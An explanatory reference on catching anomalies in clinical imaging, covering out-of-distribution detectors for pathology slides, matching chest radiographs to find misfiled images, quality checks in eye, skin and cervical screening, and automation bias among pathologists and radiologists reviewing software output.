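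The AUROC for separating uncommon from common findings was 0.950 in the stomach and 0.910 in the colon. A threshold that flagged all 100 uncommon stomach cases marked 36.2% of the common ones as needing no special attention. In the colon, a threshold that flagged every uncommon case marked only 4.2% of the common ones this way, mainly because the detector did poorly on a harmless brown discoloration and a bacterial infection that appears as a thin fuzzy line on the surface. Leaving out those two conditions raised the share to 22.3%. In LMU's *AI in medicine*, one of the researchers estimates that a quarter to a third of cases could be diagnosed automatically, which is close to both 36.2% and 22.3%.

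The claim that this would carry no risk of missing a rare disease is too strong. Zero misses in 100 slides is consistent with a true miss rate of 3%, and the researchers set the threshold so that none of these same slides would be missed. Damaged tissue also raised the scores, though less than disease did. A patch with an artefact scored higher than a normal patch about 76% of the time in the stomach and 81% in the colon.

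### Text and single-slide prototypes

Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, describe a detector called ZIO that needs no training of its own. It relies on a vision-language foundation model, in which a slide's vector lies near the vector of a sentence describing it. ZIO builds one reference vector, or prototype, for each diagnosis on the list:

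1. Put the names of the diagnosis into several standard sentences, convert each sentence to a vector and average them.
2. Convert one slide with that diagnosis to a vector.
3. Average the text vector and the slide vector with equal weight, and rescale the result to length 1.

A new slide's score is its similarity to the closest prototype. One version uses TITAN, which gives each slide a single vector. Another uses CONCH, which gives each patch a vector, and averages the ten patches that best match each diagnosis.

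Kahya and colleagues evaluated ZIO on more than 14,700 slides from five public consortia. In most tests, the familiar slides showed the two main types of lung cancer. They called cancers that look quite different "far-OOD" and gland-forming cancers from other organs "near-OOD", since one of the two lung cancers also forms glands. The last column of the table gives the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, which is the share of unfamiliar slides accepted as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar slides. All figures are for the TITAN version.

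| Unfamiliar slides | Familiar slides | AUROC | Unfamiliar slides let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody stains (very far) | Lung cancers | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| Glioblastoma, a brain cancer (far) | Lung cancers | 0.99 | 4.9% |
| Melanoma (far) | Lung cancers | 0.95 | 34.1% |
| Cancer of the womb lining (far) | Lung cancers | 0.94 | 37.7% |
| Colon cancer (near) | Lung cancers | 0.99 | 6.4% |
| Pancreatic cancer (near) | Lung cancers | 0.97 | 18.9% |
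| Breast cancer (near) | Lung cancers | 0.95 | 25.1% |
| Rare lung cancers | Lung cancers | 0.87 | Not reported |
| 15 types of meningioma | Seven rare brain tumours | 0.97 | 16.2% |
| All 118 other brain tumour types | Seven rare brain tumours | 0.93 | 28.0% |

The labels "near" and "far" predict the results poorly, since ZIO found colon cancer much easier to reject than melanoma. Results with high AUROCs also differ widely in the last column. Even with an AUROC of 0.95, a quarter of the breast cancers would receive a lung cancer diagnosis at this threshold.

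Suppose a laboratory receives specimens from 1,000 ordinary lung cancers and 12 breast cancers that have spread to the lung. If ZIO performed as in the table, it would refer 9 of the 12 metastases and miss 3. It would also refer 50 of the ordinary lung cancers, so about one referral in seven would be justified. Real metastases might be harder to detect, because the tests used slides of cancers in their original organs, with no lung tissue around them.

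ZIO had a higher average AUROC than all 40 competing methods. On pancreatic cancer it let through 19%, compared with 51% for Mahalanobis distance and 79% for maximum softmax probability. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because the competing methods need a trained classifier and the researchers used ResNet-18, a network designed for images, to classify vectors of a few hundred numbers. They chose it because most of the methods were designed for networks of that kind.

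Much of ZIO's strength probably comes from the foundation model. A prototype made from text alone had an AUROC of 0.91 on pancreatic cancer, the same as Mahalanobis distance. But when the familiar slides had antibody stains and the unfamiliar ones were brain tumours in ordinary stain, the text prototype had an AUROC of only 0.15, so it ranked most pairs of familiar and unfamiliar slides the wrong way round. Adding one example slide raised this to almost 1.

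Across 30 random choices of example slide, the share of womb cancers let through had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so a laboratory would do well to try several.

The patch version was usually weaker. It let through 80% of the colon cancers from one consortium and 71% of the 118 brain tumour types. Kahya and colleagues suggest that single patches may lack the wider context needed to tell similar brain tumours apart.

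### Thresholds at other hospitals

Kahya and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pocevičiūtė and colleagues, which showed that existing pathology detectors do not generalize well to slides from other institutions. One likely reason is that a threshold set at one hospital does not suit another hospital's slides. Suppose familiar slides at the hospital that developed a detector have normally distributed scores with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. If the detector refers slides that score below 8.36, it will refer 5% of these. If a second hospital's stain lowers every score by 1, the detector will refer 26% of that hospital's familiar slides. If the stain raises every score by 1, the detector will refer only 0.4%, but more unfamiliar slides will pass because their scores rise too.

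The second hospital could reset the threshold on its own familiar slides. With 200 slides, τ would lie just above the tenth lowest score, and the hospital would probably refer between 2% and 8% of later slides. Resetting corrects a uniform shift in scores but cannot help if the new stain also makes familiar and unfamiliar slides harder to separate.

Dippel and colleagues found some loss of this second kind. On slides from Munich, scanned on a different scanner, the AUROC stayed at about 0.945 in the stomach but fell from 0.910 to 0.859 in the colon. The test was easier than routine use, because the researchers excluded slides with pronounced tearing peculiar to the Munich laboratory and matched the severity of inflammation to the Berlin cases.

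ZIO's results on unfamiliar slides were steadier. Its AUROC for breast cancer stayed between 0.95 and 0.96 whether the slides came from the same consortium as the lung cancers or from either of two others, so laboratory signatures probably do not explain its success with breast cancer. But the familiar slides in each test came from a single consortium, so the tables do not show how many lung cancers from a new hospital ZIO would refer by mistake.

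### Small abnormal areas and ordinary-looking slides

A slide-level score combines information from thousands of patches, which can hide a small abnormal area. Suppose a slide has 1,000 patches, ten of which show a rare tumour. Each tumour patch has an anomaly score of 0.9 and each normal patch 0.1, where a higher score means a more unusual patch.

| How the software combines the patches | Slide with tumour | Slide without tumour |
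|---|---|---|
| Average of all patches | 0.108 | 0.1 |
| Average of the highest 10% | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| Average of the highest 1% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The last rule looks best only because every normal patch in the example has the same score. On real slides, folds, blood and section edges would be among the highest-scoring 1% of patches, so the rule would raise many false alarms. Dippel and colleagues' choice of 10% is a compromise that misses some small lesions.

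ZIO's patch version has the opposite weakness, because it averages the ten patches that most resemble a familiar diagnosis. If ten patches match lung cancer well, the slide passes, whatever the rest contains. A floater would usually have no effect on this score, though it might still change the diagnosis. Scoring regions separately would help, but it would give each slide many more chances of a false alarm.

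Detection is more limited for anomalies that leave the image looking ordinary, because a slide that resembles the training slides gets a familiar score whichever patient the tissue came from. The table gives the likely result for each kind of anomaly, inferred from the ZIO figures and how the scores work.

| Anomaly | What the slide shows | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Antibody stain filed as routine stain | Unfamiliar colours | Referral |
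| Tissue from the wrong organ | Anything from very strange to quite similar tissue | Referral in most cases |
| Rare tumour | Often something close to a common tumour | Referral in some cases |
| Floater from another organ | Mostly familiar tissue | Usually none |
| Floater from the same organ | Familiar tissue | None |
| Biopsy that missed the tumour | Normal tissue | None |
| Two men's prostate cores swapped | Ordinary prostate | None |

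### Novelty scores or broader models for rare disease

Supporters of novelty scores argue that adding diseases to a classifier's list cannot replace detecting unfamiliar ones, because too few examples exist. Dippel and colleagues searched the Charité's archives back to 2000 and found only one slide each for nine of the 19 kinds of malignant stomach tumour in their collection. Nobody can train and test an ordinary classifier on one slide, and some patients will have diseases that no collection contains.

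A novelty score only has to flag slides for a pathologist, but it gives the pathologist little help in interpreting them. A slide marked "unfamiliar" may show a lymphoma, a tissue fold or a harmless variation. A program that refers 50 ordinary slides per 1,000 will also produce mostly false alarms for any disease rare enough to need this safeguard.

The case for broader models rests on foundation models, which need fewer labelled slides for each new diagnosis than older networks. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* counts rare cancer detection among their remarkable capabilities, and TRUECAM has worked with 46 cancer types. A broad model can name the rare disease, so the pathologist knows which further stains to order. Many of the diseases that novelty studies treat as unknown are also not rare. Of the 31 malignant colon slides in the Charité collection, 23 showed ordinary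 colorectal adenocarcinoma, which developers could easily include in training. High detection rates for such cases are weak evidence of how well a method detects rare diseases.

Sensitivity is a problem for both approaches. *Subspecialty-Specific Foundation Model for Intelligent Gastrointestinal Pathology* (2025), which argues for models specialized in one organ system, states that early cancer screening needs near-perfect sensitivity. A model with a longer list of diseases still assigns every unlisted disease to one of its categories. A longer list can even make unfamiliar slides harder to detect. In a method like ZIO, a slide's score is its similarity to the closest prototype, so adding prototypes can raise an unfamiliar slide's score but never lower it.

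The disagreement depends largely on how much a rare disease resembles a common one. Novelty scores work best on diseases that look unlike anything on the list and worst on close relatives, as ZIO's AUROC of 0.87 for rare lung cancers suggests. Labelled examples help most with these close relatives. The seven familiar brain tumours in the ZIO study were rare, and ZIO built each prototype from the tumour's name and a single slide. A small collection of slides may therefore be enough to add a rare tumour to such a detector's list, although recognizing a slide as familiar is easier than naming the tumour.

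The better safeguard is therefore probably a broad model with a novelty score for anything outside its list. The mouse liver system already works this way on a small scale, naming common kinds of damage, such as inflammation and dead tissue, and marking anything else as unknown. Dippel and colleagues also recommend combining their detector with a classifier for common findings.

Zhang and colleagues propose that pathologists label the slides that the system refers, so that developers can add new diagnoses over time. Each addition would require a new threshold and a new check of how many familiar slides the system refers. The method would also collect only the rare diseases that the score detects, so close relatives of common tumours would stay underrepresented unless someone searched for them separately.

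## Radiographs, eye and skin photographs, and cytology

A pathologist who doubts a slide can usually ask for another section from the same block. Radiographs and photographs leave no tissue to re-examine, and a cervical screening sample leaves at most some fluid in a vial. The same classes of anomaly occur in these images, but staff have to check a doubtful one against something else, such as an earlier image, a repeat photograph or a new sample.

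### Radiographs filed under the wrong patient

A hospital's digital archive stores each radiograph with a header that gives the patient's name, date of birth and other details. If a radiographer picks the wrong name at the machine, a good image goes into another patient's folder.

Ueda and Morishita (2023), in *Patient Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning for Preventing Human Errors*, cite a misfiling rate of 0.075% at one hospital, or 75 in 100,000. Health Imaging describes an Emory University study that found a much lower rate. Researchers searched the reports of 1.7 million examinations for "incorrect patient" and "wrong patient" and found 67 near misses. In 52% of these, or about 2 in 100,000 examinations, images had gone into another patient's folder. In the rest, a radiologist had dictated a report from another patient's images. Portable chest radiographs were the most common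 source of problems. The search could find only errors that somebody had noticed and described in those words, so the higher rate is probably closer to the truth.

A doctor can also order an examination for the wrong patient. Kneifati-Hayek, Geist and Applebaum (2024), in *Retrospective cohort study of wrong-patient imaging order errors*, estimate that this happens with 51.5 of every 100,000 imaging orders, and that staff catch 50 such errors for each one that reaches a patient. The resulting image is correctly labelled with the name of the person it shows, so comparing images would not reveal that the examination was meant for someone else.

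### Matching chest radiographs to a person

Software recognizes patients poorly from tissue slides but quite reliably from chest radiographs. The shape of the ribs, lungs and collarbones differs between people and changes little in adults.

Macpherson, Hutchinson and colleagues (2023), in *Patient Reidentification from Chest Radiographs*, describe a typical design. A neural network converts each radiograph into a vector of between 4 and 128 numbers. During training it sees three images at a time: an image a, another image p of the same patient, and an image n of a different patient. Training reduces the loss

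max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m),

where d is the distance between two vectors and m is a margin. If the same-patient distance is 0.4, the different-patient distance is 0.5 and m is 0.2, the loss is 0.1, and the network adjusts to widen the gap. Once the different patient is farther away by at least the margin, the loss is 0. A simple formula then turns the distance between any two images into a probability that they show the same person, with 0.5 as the cut-off. The network can compare patients it has never seen, so a hospital would not have to retrain it for each new arrival.

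In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) used a related design in which two identical network branches process the two images and further layers compare the results. They trained it on 800,000 pairs from a public American collection and tested it on 100,000 pairs from other patients, half of them showing the same person twice. It classified 95.55% of the pairs correctly, with an AUROC of 0.994. Without further training, it also correctly classified 94.4% of pairs from CheXpert, a different hospital's collection. A version of the network with slightly lower overall accuracy recognized 97% of same-patient pairs taken less than a year apart and 86% of those taken twelve years apart. New disease in the later image made almost no difference.

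Packhäuser and colleagues presented their result as a threat to privacy, because an outsider could link an anonymous image in a public dataset to a named patient. Researchers now try to remove identifying information from images before releasing them. According to *LAPIS* (2026), one such method lowered the AUROC for recognizing patients from 0.818 to 0.577. A hospital can still check its own archive, because it keeps the original images.

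To find misfiled images, the software would compare each new radiograph with the previous one in the same folder and raise an alarm if they seemed to show different people. Because misfiling is rare, the share of alarms that are correct depends mainly on how often the software wrongly judges that two images of one patient show different people. The table applies published error rates to 100,000 radiographs, 75 of them misfiled, and assumes that every patient has an earlier image. The rates for Ueda and Morishita's program are equal error rates, measured at the threshold where the share of mismatched pairs it misses equals the share of matched pairs it wrongly flags.

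| Program and test images | Misfiled images found, of 75 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packhäuser and colleagues, American public collection | 74 | 7,100 | 1 in 100 |
| Ueda and Morishita, Spanish public collection | 73 | 2,700 | 1 in 40 |
| Ueda and Morishita, Japanese university hospital | 75 | 510 | 1 in 8 |
| Ueda and Morishita, Japanese screening programme | 75 | 56 | More than half |

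The last row is the most favourable case because everyone in the screening programme had the same view, taken from the back to the front of the chest, on the same type of equipment. Sick patients often have the opposite view because they cannot stand. When Ueda and Morishita searched the Spanish collection for each patient's earlier image, the program ranked the right person first for 91% of images if both were back-to-front, and for about 71% if the views differed. This drop matters because bedside chest radiographs, the kind most prone to misfiling at Emory, are normally front-to-back. The program also did worse on young children, whose bodies change and who were absent from the training data.

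*UK Multi-hospital Longitudinal Chest Radiograph Dataset for Patient Reidentification (2006–2019)*, which describes the training images from six British hospitals, reports that some badly aligned or cropped images in the public test collections also caused false matches. A false match is worse than a missed one here because it would let a misfiled image through.

Some of the apparent errors came from errors in the hospital's records. At the Japanese university hospital, the program ranked the right patient first for 75% of images but among the top two for 98%. Ueda and Morishita explain that the hospital had sometimes given a returning patient a second identity number, so the program was marked wrong when it matched an image to the same person's other number. A hospital could use the same comparison to find duplicate records.

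Radiologists are about as good as software at judging whether two chest radiographs, seen side by side, come from the same patient. In *Screening Patient Misidentification Errors Using a Deep Learning Model of Chest Radiography*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024) gave 240 pairs to seven radiologists, who averaged 90.0% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for the program. The two most experienced readers averaged 93.5%. The published abstract gives the number of same-patient pairs as 160, but *A Study on Patient Similarity Measurement with Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Kim's 2024 thesis on the same experiment, gives it as 180. The accuracies are less impressive than they look, because a reader who called every pair a match would have scored 67% by the first count and 75% by the second.

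Radiologists are much worse at recognizing patients from memory. Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk*, showed each of 33 readers ten chest radiographs. At least a day later, each reader saw new images of six of the same patients, mixed with images of six patients they had not seen. The readers recognized half of the returning patients and wrongly thought they had seen a fifth of the others.

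No hospital appears to use matching routinely to find misfiled radiographs. Ueda and Morishita wrote in 2023 that such methods had not entered clinical use. The program from Macpherson and colleagues is for research only and has no regulatory clearance, and Kim and colleagues tested theirs only on past images.

### Wrong view, body part or side

The header also records which part of the body an image shows and from which direction. In a front-to-back chest view, the heart lies farther from the detector and looks larger, so a program designed for back-to-front views may report an enlarged heart in a healthy patient.

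In *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* (Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists checked radiograph headers at two institutions. They changed the body part for 3.9% of radiographs at the first institution and 12.8% at the second, and the view for 3.3% of chest radiographs at the first. The body-part program, trained at the first institution, correctly classified 98.5% of images at the second.

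Wrong body-part labels are far more common than specimen swaps, so alarms for them would be much more reliable. Of the 91,490 radiographs at the second institution, about 11,700 had the wrong body part in the header, and the program misidentified the body part in about 1,400. If an alarm were raised whenever the program's reading differed from the header, roughly nine in ten alarms would be real. Some headers may have counted as wrong only because the study classed images of the upper spine as chest, so another hospital might find fewer errors.

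Left and right are harder to check, because a left knee looks like a mirror image of a right one. Radiographers therefore place a lead "L" or "R" beside the limb before the exposure. *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning* cites the case of a premature baby who died after a radiograph was taken without a marker and doctors drained the wrong side of the chest. It also cites a study that found correctly placed markers on only 32% of images. Digital equipment lets staff add the letter on screen afterwards, and *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use* notes that this has increased the number of wrong and missing markers.

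Filice and Frantz (2019), in *Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms to Determine Laterality in Radiographs*, reviewed 4,619 limb examinations at a Washington hospital. The header omitted the side in 15% of them and contradicted the lead marker in 23 (0.5%). They combined a program that classified the whole image with one that located the marker's letters. On 100 new examinations, the combination labelled 99 correctly and left the other unchanged.

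The programs mainly read the lead letter, which the researchers treated as the truth. They can therefore check the header, but not whether the radiographer used the correct marker. If someone puts an "R" beside a left knee, the program will confirm the mistake, just as a barcode scan will confirm the wrong tissue if it carries the right code. Radiographers also sometimes add their initials to the marker, and an "R" or an "L" among them can mislead the program.

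### Eye photographs too poor to grade

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and screening programmes photograph the back of the eye to find this damage before sight fails. A small pupil, a cataract or a bright room can make the photograph too dark or hazy to judge.

Strict quality control can burden patients and nurses, as happened with Google's early system for grading such photographs. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied the system in 11 clinics in Thailand in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Nurses took the photographs, often in rooms they could not darken, and the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) in the first six months. The study's rules required patients with rejected images to see an eye specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day's lost pay. Nurses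 were frustrated because some of the rejected images looked healthy to them.

More than 21% of patients may have at least one image rejected, because each person has two eyes. If rejections were independent, the figure would be 38%. But the same cause, such as small pupils or a bright room, tends to affect both eyes, so the true figure is probably between 21% and 38%.

Fewer photographs are rejected when staff can retake them. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested another system, IDx-DR, in the United States. Operators retook poor photographs and used drops to widen the pupils if necessary. The system gave a result for 96.1% of the participants whose photographs specialists could grade. This rate is not directly comparable with the Thai one, which counts images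 and includes some that no one could have graded. But retaking a photograph takes a few minutes, so a system that explains the fault while the patient is still there can avoid many referrals.

### Marked and unfamiliar skin images

Doctors often mark the skin with violet ink before removing a suspicious mole, and they place a ruler beside lesions that worry them. Ink and rulers therefore appear more often in photographs of cancerous lesions, and a program can learn to treat them as signs of cancer.

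*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Convolutional Neural Network for Melanoma Recognition* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested a commercially available program on dermoscopic images (close-ups taken through a lit magnifier) of 23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles, with and without ink on the skin.

| Images | Melanomas found | Harmless moles called melanoma |
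|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 |
| With ink, cropped to the mole | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 |

The ink would have looked harmless, or even helpful, if judged by sensitivity alone. Cropping the images removed the problem, but it also removes the surrounding skin, which may be useful in other cases.

Cropping does not help when a condition is missing from the program's list. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis using dermoscopy images* (2022), by Combalia, Codella and colleagues, compared dermatologists with programs from an international competition. The programs did better than the dermatologists on most of the listed diagnoses. On conditions absent from the training data, dermatologists were right 26% of the time and the programs 6%. Out-of-distribution scores are meant to flag such conditions,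 but the dermatologists' low score suggests that many of these lesions also look ordinary to people. A biopsy is the usual way to settle the diagnosis in such cases.

### Cervical cytology

In cervical screening, a nurse or doctor brushes cells from the neck of the womb and rinses them into a vial of preservative. A machine spreads some of the cells in a thin layer on a slide, and a specialist looks for early signs of cancer.

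Unlike most of tissue pathology, cervical cytology has a numerical standard for sample size. The Bethesda System, the standard scheme for reporting these slides, sets a minimum of about 5,000 well-preserved surface cells on a liquid-based slide. If the cells cover a circle 20 millimetres across, that is about 16 per square millimetre, or roughly four in each high-magnification field of view. A sample is also unsatisfactory if blood or inflammation hides more than three quarters of the cells. American guidelines generally recommend that a patient with an unsatisfactory sample return for a new one within two to four months.

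Under the scheme, a slide with too few cells still counts as satisfactory if any of them look abnormal, because a small sample can show that disease is present but can't rule it out. Automated systems should likewise abstain on such slides only when they would otherwise report a normal result. A program that discarded them before looking for cancer would miss some of the most urgent cases.

Cytology laboratories have used automated screening for decades, mostly with a person still in charge. One widely used imager selects 22 fields on each slide for a specialist, who examines the whole slide if any of them looks suspicious. Another ranks slides by risk and can set aside up to a quarter as needing no human review. *Automation-assisted versus manual reading of cervical cytology (MAVARIC)* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) reports a randomized trial in England in which assisted reading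 was 8% less sensitive than manual reading for moderate or severe precancerous changes. The trial tested older machines, whereas newer systems scan the whole slide and present a gallery of the most suspicious cells.

### What each field can check against

| Field | Second source | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographs | An earlier image of the same patient | Another person's image in the folder | Errors at a first visit, and examinations ordered for the wrong person |
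| Eye photographs | A repeat photograph, with drops if needed | Haze, darkness and poor aim | Two patients' names exchanged, if the repeat goes under the same wrong name |
| Skin photographs | A cropped or repeat photograph, then a biopsy | Effects of ink and rulers; the biopsy can also name an unlisted disease | Lesions that look harmless enough for nobody to take a biopsy |
| Cervical cytology | A second slide from the vial, or a new sample | Too few cells, or cells hidden by blood | A swapped vial, unless staff take a new sample |

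A second source, like a DNA reference sample, can reveal a wrong name only if the same mistake did not affect it. A second slide from a mislabelled vial will be consistent with the first, and so will a test of the same fluid for human papillomavirus, the main cause of cervical cancer. An earlier radiograph is usually independent because staff took it on another day, and using it requires nothing more from the patient. A new cervical sample is equally independent but requires another appointment, so laboratories have reason to request one only when the first sample is inadequate or a result is inconsistent with other findings.

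## What human review catches and misses

Pathologists can check a slide against the block and the patient's history, so human review can catch anomalies that software cannot detect. This works only if someone opens the slide and does not simply accept the software's answer.

### Four ways of working

The most cautious arrangement is for the pathologist to make a diagnosis first and then check it against the software's output. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 386 cases at two English hospitals, as part of the Articulate Pro study. The software, Paige Prostate, marks suspicious areas and suggests a grade. After seeing its output, and usually consulting a colleague if it disagreed with them, the pathologists changed 21 diagnoses (5.4%). Five of the changes could have affected treatment. Nineteen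 altered only the grade of a cancer the pathologist had already found. Of the other two, one changed from "benign" to cancer and one from "benign" to "suspicious for cancer".

Alternatively, the pathologist can see the system's output from the start. Articulate Pro switched to this arrangement in its last phase.

Software can also sort cases before anyone reads them, to put urgent ones first or remove some from the queue. *Attention-Based Whole-Slide Image Compression Achieves Pathologist-Level Prescreening of Multiorgan Routine Histopathology Biopsies* (Aswolinskiy, 2025) describes a program of this kind that matched small panels of pathologists on colon and cervix biopsies. The program merges the tissue from several slides of a block into one image, so a floater on one slide would become part of the image used for the block's result.

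Finally, software can send its report to the treating doctor without a pathologist's review. The table shows which anomalies a person could still notice in each arrangement.

| Way of working | Damage and foreign tissue | Tissue from the wrong organ | Swap between similar specimens, or a biopsy that missed the tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist reads first, software checks | Yes, on every slide | Yes | Only if the result does not fit the history |
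| Both read together | Yes, if the pathologist looks beyond the marked areas | Yes | Only if the result does not fit the history |
| Software sorts cases | Yes, on slides that a pathologist opens | Yes, on slides that a pathologist opens | Only in cases that a pathologist reads, and only against the history |
| Software reports without review | Only if laboratory staff notice it on the glass or a quality check refers the slide | Only if an organ check or laboratory staff notice it | Only if the treating doctor notices that the report does not fit the patient |

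When specimens are swapped, the pathologist and the program both read the wrong tissue, so their agreement does not reveal the error. Agreement might even reassure a pathologist who had begun to suspect a mix-up.

Reading first does not make the pathologist fully independent of the software either. In one of the two Articulate Pro cases that changed from benign, the pathologist had already seen the tiny suspicious area and considered ordering another stain, but recorded the case as benign partly because the software's check was still to come. The software then marked the area, and the final diagnosis was cancer. In a simple count, this would be a cancer that the software found and the pathologist missed, although the pathologist would probably have ordered the stain if there had been no software check.

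Sorting can also remove a second human reader. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that when their program is confident of cancer, one pathologist should sign the report without a colleague's review. This would have applied to 172 of 250 biopsies, all 172 of which were cancer, and to 225 of 271 frozen sections, two of which were benign. They chose the confidence cut-offs on the same patients, so the error rate elsewhere will probably be higher. A colleague's review also gives a second chance to notice a floater or a diagnosis that does not fit the history, and the program's accuracy does not measure those benefits.

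### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) measured it in 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff. Participants estimated the percentage of cells in an image that were tumour cells, which laboratories need to know because some genetic tests are unreliable when tumour DNA is scarce. They judged 20 images alone, then the same 20 two weeks later with a program's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half of the images.

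An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the program's help, participants switched to the program's side of 25%. These switches corrected 29 wrong estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong, which gives the study's 7% rate of automation bias (38 of 560).

The chance that a reader gives in to wrong advice must be higher than that rate, because the 560 estimates include many for which the program was right. However, nobody judged the images twice without the program, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency. Assistance also reduced the average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

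Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, with 19 cases in each condition. The resulting errors were larger, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4, though 19 cases are few. Participants also moved further towards the program's figure. If I is a person's first estimate, A the program's and F the final one, their reliance on the program is

R = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|).

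Someone who first says 20%, sees the program's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a reliance of 0.5. Average reliance was 0.49 without the time limit and 0.55 with it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data further in *Stuck on Suggestions* and found that participants relied on the program less if they were more experienced and more if they felt more confident while using it.

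The images varied in stain and included some dead tissue, but the experiment did not test contaminants or swaps. Participants received no clinical history, so they could not have noticed a swap.

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), a study of throat biopsies, comes closer to the anomalies in this reference. Eight pathologists read 115 slides with and without software, at least two weeks apart. The software misread six of the 39 slides with invasive cancer. Although the study was not designed to test damaged slides, five of these errors involved them. Four slides had sections cut at a slant, and one had crushed tissue. In the sixth misread slide, the cancer was hidden under a normal surface.

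In 48 readings of these six slides with the software's wrong answer on the screen, the eight pathologists missed the cancer 19 times. In five of those 19 readings, the same pathologist had found the cancer without the software. The pathologists would probably have missed the cancer in the other 14 anyway, so the software did less harm than the 19 misses suggest.

The software had marked all six answers as low in confidence, but the less experienced pathologists followed them anyway. Across all low-confidence slides, assistance barely changed the readers' agreement with the reference diagnosis. The researchers suggest a pop-up alert, but readers may learn to dismiss alerts too.

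In a larger trial by Guo and colleagues, eight pathologists each read 658 lung cases with and without software, four weeks apart. The software was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, equivalent to 15 cases read by all eight pathologists, so the trial gives little evidence on the effect of wrong advice. The final diagnosis matched the software's wrong answer in 93 of the 120 readings. The pathologist had also been wrong without the software in 81 of these and right in the other 12.

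The pathologists were right on their own in at most 39 of the 120 readings, and in 12 of those they gave up the right answer after wrong advice, a loss of at least three in ten. This is probably the most relevant figure for anomalies such as a stray piece of bladder, which a pathologist would usually recognize alone but which can mislead software. However, none of the trial's four tasks involved contaminated or swapped specimens.

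An older liver cancer study had a similar result. *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* reports that wrong advice multiplied 11 pathologists' odds of a correct diagnosis by 0.253. That would reduce the accuracy of a reader who is otherwise right 90% of the time to about 70%.

The effects in mammography are larger, possibly because readers look less closely at cancers the software misses. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten breast screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. When the software wrongly gave the all-clear, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. If pathologists behave the same way, a floater or a fold in an area the software leaves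 unmarked would get less attention than without the software.

Experience reduces the influence of wrong automated suggestions on human reviewers but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists received suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

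### How much assistance helps

The gains on ordinary slides were larger than these losses. In the lung trial, assistance raised accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7% and cut the median reading time from 95 to 76 seconds. Less experienced pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points and senior ones 4.4. With assistance, 477 diagnoses changed from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong.

The software also had a net benefit in the throat study, despite the errors it caused. The eight pathologists missed invasive cancer in 54 of 312 readings without it and in 35 with it.

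*A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) reports that pathologists were more than three times as likely to be right with assistance. This presumably refers to odds rather than probability, since a probability above one third cannot triple. In the Paige Prostate study that the FDA considered, 16 pathologists read 527 slides, and CAP TODAY's *Paige Prostate software receives FDA approval* (2021) gives an average improvement of 7.3% in cancer detection.

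The savings in routine work are less consistent. When pathologists in Articulate Pro used the software from the start, the share of cases needing extra antibody stains fell at all three hospitals, from 39% to 24%, from 26% to 14% and from 40% to 21%. The average time to a report fell by 30 hours at one hospital, but the changes at the other two were not statistically significant. The study compared periods before and after the software arrived, so other changes could have contributed. It included consecutive cases, some with ordinary slide artefacts, but its main results do not separate those slides from the rest.

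These studies are good evidence for assistance on typical slides. They provide much less evidence about anomalies, which are too rare to affect average accuracy much. If software misled every reader on one slide in 1,000, accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, far less than the gains above.

### Referrals and vigilance

Suppose a laboratory scans 1,000 slides a day and its software refers 5% of them to a person, who spends two minutes on each. That makes 50 slides and 100 minutes of work a day. If five of the 1,000 slides have an anomaly that could change the report, and the software refers four of them, the other 46 referrals are false alarms. Review then takes 25 minutes for each such anomaly found.

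The fifth anomalous slide each day goes through without referral, or 250 a year in a laboratory that works 250 days. A person will still see those slides if a pathologist reads every case, but not if the software alone reports the 950 slides it does not refer.

Two minutes may be enough to recognize a fold or a floater, but tracing a suspected swap through the block, the bench records and perhaps a DNA test takes far longer. The 100 minutes are therefore a minimum.

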